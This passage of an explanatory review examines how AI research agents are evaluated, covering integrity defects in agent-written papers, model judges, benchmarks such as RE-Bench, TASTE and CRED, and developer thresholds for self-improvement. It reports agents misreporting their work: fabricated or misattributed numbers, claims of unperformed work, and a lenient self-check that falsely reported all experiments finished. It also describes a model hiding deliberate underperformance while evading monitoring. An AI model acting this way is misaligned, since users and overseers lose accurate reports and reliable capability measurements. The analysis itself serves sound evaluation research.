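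Claude Code also scored half a point more than Codex on the manuscripts, although six times as many of its papers did not match the files. When reviewers had the code and logs, the two agents scored almost the same. The change of reviewers and instructions may explain some of the drop in scores, but the mismatches are in the papers themselves. Codex had fewer mismatches, but the experiments were too limited in 41% of its papers, for example because they used one small dataset, compared with 26% of Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference.

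Later agents are more careful, but their papers still have many defects. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory like this one and have no metric to improve. For each, the scientist approved a list of conditions that a successful paper must meet, and the agent could read this list before it started.

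Each agent submitted a paper, its code and its logs. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked whether the paper was faithful to the work, whether all the required material was there, and whether the result met the scientist's conditions for success. It graded each submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if it passed in at least three of them.

Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The judge found at least one integrity defect in 114 of them. The paper did not match the code in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

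The pass mark was very strict. An agent that has a 98% chance of meeting each of 40 independent conditions will meet all 40 only 45% of the time. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions across its papers and 83.6% of the others. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed that part. Some of the papers may therefore have been fairly good even though none passed overall, but a scientist would still have had to find and repair their faults.

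Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Signs of cheating, such as results written directly into the code, were rare. A misattributed number still misleads the reader, but it may come from carelessness. It also requires a different check from a fabricated one, because a search for the number anywhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed values.

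Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. The program left about three-quarters of the numbers uncertified, but most of those were correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number more closely, not proof of an error. The team also regraded 30 submissions with a judge from another company. The second judge ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The figure of 114 therefore depends heavily on the judge, even if the finding that defects are common does not.

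Some defects began with the agents' checks of their own work. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found checks that were too lenient in 58 of them. Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then based its completeness check on that program's list, so the check reported that all 41 experiments had finished. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of meeting it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluation did.

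Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked required files, such as a plan written before the experiments or a log for each training run, so graders could not check those records. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the conventional paper with a package that links each claim to the raw output and preserves failed attempts. On existing tests of replication and research engineering, this format raised the success rate for reproducing results from 57.4% to 64.4%. It could also expose the kind of selection that the InnovationEval agents did not report, if the software records every run automatically and the agent cannot choose which ones to keep.

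### Why finding errors differs from judging promise

Under this proposal, programs would check the facts and human reviewers would judge significance and novelty. Recent tests of model judges support this division. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced CRED, a benchmark that measures how well models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best model found about 83%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol found 99%.

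The 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single error, of a type in the researchers' own classification. Models found a smaller share when a paper contained several errors, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to when a person should check. A detection rate also does not count false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain an error, and a verifier finds all 10 but also flags 20% of the sound papers. It would flag 28 papers, 18 of them sound. Even so, few human reviewers would likely find nearly every planted error.

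Models did far worse when they had to judge which research was worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and it uses that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

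Fable 5 did best, with 60%, against 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would score 77%. Both figures are imprecise. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the uncertainty is larger still because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. The human estimate comes from comparing scores given by researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. A more common method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

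Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often favoured the closer answer, which accounted for part of their weakness. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

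Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. The habit of rewarding the closer answer could push a model below 50%, but bad luck could do the same on such a small test.

Errors are easier to grade than the promise of a proposal because a verifier can compare two things that already exist, such as a number in a paper and the number in a log. A proposal's promise depends on experiments that nobody has run and on how much their results would matter. When Baig and colleagues analysed why their researchers disagreed, they found that in 32% of cases someone had misread the text, been confused by it or not known of earlier work, which more careful checking could resolve. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about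 what would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

This also affects how quickly models can improve. Developers can plant thousands of errors, measure exactly how many a model finds and train it to find more. But they have few labels for how promising a piece of research is, and those labels are noisy. Before discussion, the safety researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

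A reviewer also has to decide which errors matter. In the shadow evaluation, the AI reviews contained many of the human experts' main objections, including the hand-picked traits and the general claim based on only a few failed signals. But these appeared among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

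*Into the Unknown* has a similar limit. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read some of the agents' papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, but with only about 69% of the comments it could assess on scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had found the discussion substantive because it included all the comparisons.

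Other evidence suggests that models can judge ideas better than TASTE implies. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research ideas from 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's ratings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts', about the same as the experts' correlation with each other (0.57). The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed least. The ideas came from six systems, so they may have varied more in quality, and been easier to tell apart, than the TASTE proposals, which all came from one.

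Experts can be wrong about what will succeed, so agreement with them is an imperfect goal. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that reviewers expected the least success from agents' proposals that had no counterpart in published research. Yet in one comparison they rated a real 2026 paper below two agents' proposals and mistook it for an AI's work. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which ideas from language models lost most of their apparent novelty once people carried them out. In a better test of judgement, models and experts would rank the same proposals, and a random sample of the proposals would be funded. The rankings could then be compared with the results, though someone would still have to decide which results were important.

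## How baselines, budgets and comparisons change conclusions about progress

The hypothetical leaf classifier got 83% of the hidden photographs right. Whether that is impressive depends on where it started, which human solution it is compared with, and how much time and money the agent and the human each had. Researchers set these conditions separately from the task, and their choices can make the same agent look superhuman or weak.

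### Two ways to express a gain

The usual normalised score is

(result − start) / (reference − start),

where "reference" is usually a human expert's score. An agent that makes no progress gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. The leaf agent, which started at 80%, got 0.3 against an expert's 90%.

If the builders had instead used a reference that a colleague wrote in an afternoon, and it scored 82%, the same agent would get 3/2 = 1.5. Someone could then report that the agent had made 50% more progress than a human. A small gap between the starting and reference scores also magnifies noise. With 1,000 test photographs, the reference's measured accuracy could easily be off by a percentage point. The agent would score 3 if the reference's accuracy were 81%, and 1 if it were 83%.

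One weak reference can distort a suite's average score. If an agent scores 0.3 on nine tasks and 6 on a tenth, its average is 0.87, which looks close to expert level, even though its median is 0.3.

Percentage improvement, the measure behind AGENT4SCI's averages, needs no reference but exaggerates gains from a low baseline. In an extreme case, a classifier that goes from recognising 1% of the cases of a rare disease to recognising 3% has improved by 200% and still misses nearly all of them. These are the two measures for four invented results:

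| Start | Agent | Reference | Normalised score | Percentage improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 90% | 0.30 | 4% |
| 80% | 83% | 82% | 1.50 | 4% |
| 40% | 83% | 90% | 0.86 | 108% |
| 1% | 3% | 90% | 0.02 | 200% |

In the third row, the final classifier is as good as in the first, but the agent started from a worse one. Both measures are higher as a result, although much of the gain may come from fixing obvious faults. Suites that supply a deliberately poor starting program, as AutoLab does, therefore need a strong reference to show whether an agent can do more than fix such faults.

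### RE-Bench and the time budget

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts on the same machine-learning problems. It used the normalised score above and had seven environments:

| Environment | What the agent or expert had to do |
|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing its behaviour |
| Optimise a kernel | Write a fast graphics-processor program for a type of running total |
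| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations had been scrambled |
| Scaling law experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division or exponentiation |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn a small language model from 2019 into a useful chatbot |
| Rust scaffolding | Write code that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems |

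Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. A score of 1, which means matching the reference solution, was therefore well above what a typical expert achieved in a working day.

The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, leading models at the time. With two hours per environment, the best agent scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were split across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted.

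The winner changed because agents and experts used their time differently. Experts first had to read the code and understand the problem, while agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast. But the agents were worse at building on what they had learned, so extra hours helped them less. The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is also relative to low expert scores, since many experts had hardly begun to raise their scores by then.

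METR said these results might overstate the agents' ability to do real research, because the environments had clear goals and quick feedback, involved little existing code, and lasted hours, whereas research projects last months. The results might also understate that ability, because METR had made only a limited effort to find the best scaffold, and an eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in model use, while an expert received about $1,855 on average.

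Agents have since passed the reference solutions. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average normalised score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On the fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the runtime from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference. The normalised score for that result depends on the scale. It would be 253/206, or about 1.2, if runtime were scored in seconds, but RE-Bench uses the logarithm of the runtime, which gives log(300/47) / log(300/94), or about 1.6.

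Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on most of the RE-Bench tasks in METR's time-horizon suite, and both models have much stronger successors. The agents' advantage is no longer limited to short budgets, though newer models may have seen RE-Bench's problems in training, since it has been public since 2024.

### Equal time or equal cost

When agents and human experts are given equal time, how much this favours the agents depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write each new version of a program, and an agent needs six minutes. If testing a version takes one minute, the expert can try seven versions in eight hours and the agent 68. If testing takes an hour, the expert can try four and the agent seven. An agent that looks superhuman on quick experiments may therefore have only a modest lead on slow ones, even if its ideas are equally good on both.

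Comparing experts and agents at equal cost can favour agents more. At RE-Bench's prices, one expert's attempt costs as much as the model use for 15 agent runs. Including the cost of processors reduces this advantage, because experts and agents both need them. If each eight-hour attempt also used $100 of computing, an expert's attempt would cost $1,955 and an agent's $223, so the money for one expert attempt would cover about nine agent runs.

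The length of a test can change which of two agents ranks higher, as it did in AutoResearchExam, so test builders should publish scores at several budgets.

### The best run or the average run

Suppose an agent scores 0 in 70% of its runs and 1.2 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.36. If it makes eight independent runs and keeps the best, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of at least one success, and its expected score is 1.13. Compared with a person who averages 0.7 in a single attempt, the agent scores about half as much with one run and about 60% more with the best of eight.

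The best of eight runs is a reasonable measure for work like speeding up a program, where a user can test all eight versions and keep the fastest. The reported cost should then cover all eight. But if choosing the best result takes an expert's judgement or the hidden test, the user can't easily choose it, and the average is a better guide to what they will get.

People also benefit from several attempts, so comparing an agent's best run with an expert's only attempt inflates the agent's lead. RE-Bench avoided this in its 32-hour comparison by scoring both agents and experts on the best of several attempts.

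### Model or scaffold

A good scaffold can raise a score as much as a better model can. With an experimental scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 made a GPU program 427 times faster in one of Anthropic's tests, more than double its result with the company's standard scaffold. A fair comparison of models uses the same scaffold for each, but someone asking whether a model could be dangerous needs the best scaffold available, because a weak one might hide an ability that a later user would find.

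Comparisons with people have a similar problem. Experts normally use familiar tools, and may now use an AI assistant too. If a test makes them work without an assistant, the result shows whether the agent could replace an unaided expert. But companies often have to choose between the agent working alone and an expert who uses it, and the test doesn't compare those options.

### Which people, and under what rules

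"Human level" can refer to a volunteer, a specialist or the best person in the world. Suppose ten experts average 0.5 on a task and the best of them scores 1.1. An agent that scores 0.8 beats the average but not the best expert. Both comparisons are valid, but the comparison with the best expert gets harder as researchers recruit more people, because the best of 100 will usually outscore the best of ten.

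Human baselines also depend on experience with the particular problem. RE-Bench's experts knew machine learning but had to learn each environment during their eight hours. A specialist who had worked on similar problems for years could have started improving the solution much sooner. That would have narrowed the agents' early lead without any change in the agents.

The comparison also depends on whether people may revise their work after seeing a score. RE-Bench's experts could, unlike the human researchers in Anthropic's August alignment experiment.

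### What a saturated suite can still show

A suite is saturated when the best agents score so high that it no longer separates them. It can still show how cheaply and quickly agents reach that level. If two agents match the reference but one needs $200 and the other $5, the difference matters to anyone who wants to run thousands of experiments. Developers can also use a saturated suite to check that a new model isn't worse than the previous one, or to see how far smaller models lag.

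Some tasks have no fixed maximum score; a program that runs in 47 seconds, for example, could later run in 30. But scores far above the reference may come from finer and finer tuning of one script, which is weak evidence of other research skills.

Saturated tasks lose one important use, which is to show that agents cannot do a researcher's job. Failure on most eight-hour tasks was good evidence of this because the job includes such tasks, but success on them doesn't settle whether agents can do the job, because it also includes much else.

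### How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

The leading AI companies have each set thresholds for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. They report their decisions in system cards and similar documents, which describe a model's tests and risks. None of the thresholds is itself a benchmark score:

- OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines the High level of AI self-improvement by its effect on staff. A model reaches it if the effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.
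- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost.
- Anthropic's policy in early 2026 asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

Anthropic used to rely heavily on scored environments. The tasks included speeding up GPU programs, training a small language model faster and controlling a simulated four-legged robot. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, so they no longer helped rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It said it would probably stop using them.

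The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to 17% of staff disagreeing. The employees had used the model for real work, which no benchmark could reproduce, but they worked for the company whose model they were judging.

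Later decisions put more weight on how models compare with employees and with earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and on the expected trend of improvement, and said that METR's outside tests supported this judgment. It judged Claude Opus 5 similarly, describing it as "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The comparison with engineers measures a model's current ability, while the trend measures how fast models are improving. A model could therefore be far below the engineers even when progress is unusually fast, or close to them after years of steady progress.

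OpenAI has gone further, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in November 2026. Astra was the first model it had released to the public with that rating, and it placed the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below the threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for "admitting this rather than dodging". The rating does not contradict Anthropic's verdicts, because they concern different models and because a model can reach OpenAI's High level by being an excellent assistant to every researcher, without being able to replace any of them.

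OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that decide the High rating from additional ones that are only informative. OpenAI has had to change the deciding evaluations as older tests stopped being useful. The ones it used for GPT-5 in August 2025 included SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, a test of replicating research papers and a set of real changes to its own code. It has since advised developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified because of the faulty tests and contamination described earlier.

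Google DeepMind relied on RE-Bench for longer. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names machine-learning research as one of four areas where severe risks are most likely to arise. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, beating the human reference on short, clear problems, but the company still placed it below the alert threshold, the score at which it would look more closely. The company's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* grouped machine-learning research with misalignment, separately from misuse by people, and kept critical capability levels for such research.

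Scores that are too low can also distort these decisions. Most of the errors discussed so far make agents look better than they are, which would lead a company to act too early, but a model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly could lead it to act too late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could hide that it was underperforming in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. These findings don't show that either model held back on research tasks, but they weaken the argument that a low score proves a model lacks an ability.

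### Two readings of the same progress

Some researchers conclude from these results that agents can already automate research whose results can be scored. Wen and colleagues argued this after their agents far outperformed people on the weak-to-strong problem. In their view, the bottleneck is now building good evaluations, because agents can do most of the remaining search once people have a reliable measure of what they want.

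In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended work. They accept that AI has improved rapidly on the easily verified tasks. But they point out that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development, use tasks of this kind. Their main evidence for the chasm is the shadow evaluation, in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

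On both readings, agents are strong when they have a score to raise, and neither reading depends on agents already being able to choose worthwhile questions. Building good evaluations, the bottleneck in the first reading, is an example of the open-ended work that agents are weak at in the second, because someone has to decide what is worth measuring and notice what the measure leaves out.

People disagree about how much of research can become scored tasks. Suppose such tasks take up 60% of a team's time, and agents do them ten times as fast. The team's work then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it go more than 2.5 times as fast. If better evaluations increased the scored share to 90%, the same tenfold speedup would make research 5.3 times as fast.

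Building those evaluations also takes time. Suppose a question would take a researcher ten days. If a trustworthy environment takes eight days to build and the agent's result takes one day to check, the researcher saves only one day. If the environment can serve 20 questions, building and checking take an average of 1.4 days per question, but the questions will probably be similar. Scored research should therefore advance fastest where one measure can serve many experiments, as in work on making training cheaper. Agents that build environments, as in Scientist World, could save researchers more time. AutoBenchmark's results without human direction suggest that agents still need help deciding what to test.

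The other disagreement is about whether skill at scored tasks carries over to open-ended research. If it does, agents will get better at choosing questions and designing experiments as their benchmark scores rise, and the gap will eventually close. If it doesn't, developers could saturate one suite after another without getting much closer to building an independent researcher. TASTE gives some support to the second view, since leading models scored close to chance at judging research proposals, but it tests only one part of a researcher's judgement.

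Kapoor and colleagues have good evidence that a gap exists, but less evidence that it is growing, because the shadow evaluation tested models from only one period. A pass mark can also hide progress, since a paper that improves from terrible to mediocre is still rejected.

Even with results from several years, whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing could depend on how it is measured. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 50% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 5% to 20% on open-ended ones. The difference between the two rates grows from 45 to 70 percentage points, but their ratio falls from 10 to 4.5, so the gap narrows by that measure.

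Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with better models and scaffolds. The trend would be easier to interpret if they used several new questions each time, had people attempt the same questions under the same budget, and reported reviewers' full grades as well as the verdicts. If newer agents' papers improved along with their benchmark scores, that would favour the first reading. If the papers kept failing for the same reasons while the benchmarks saturated, the second would look much stronger.
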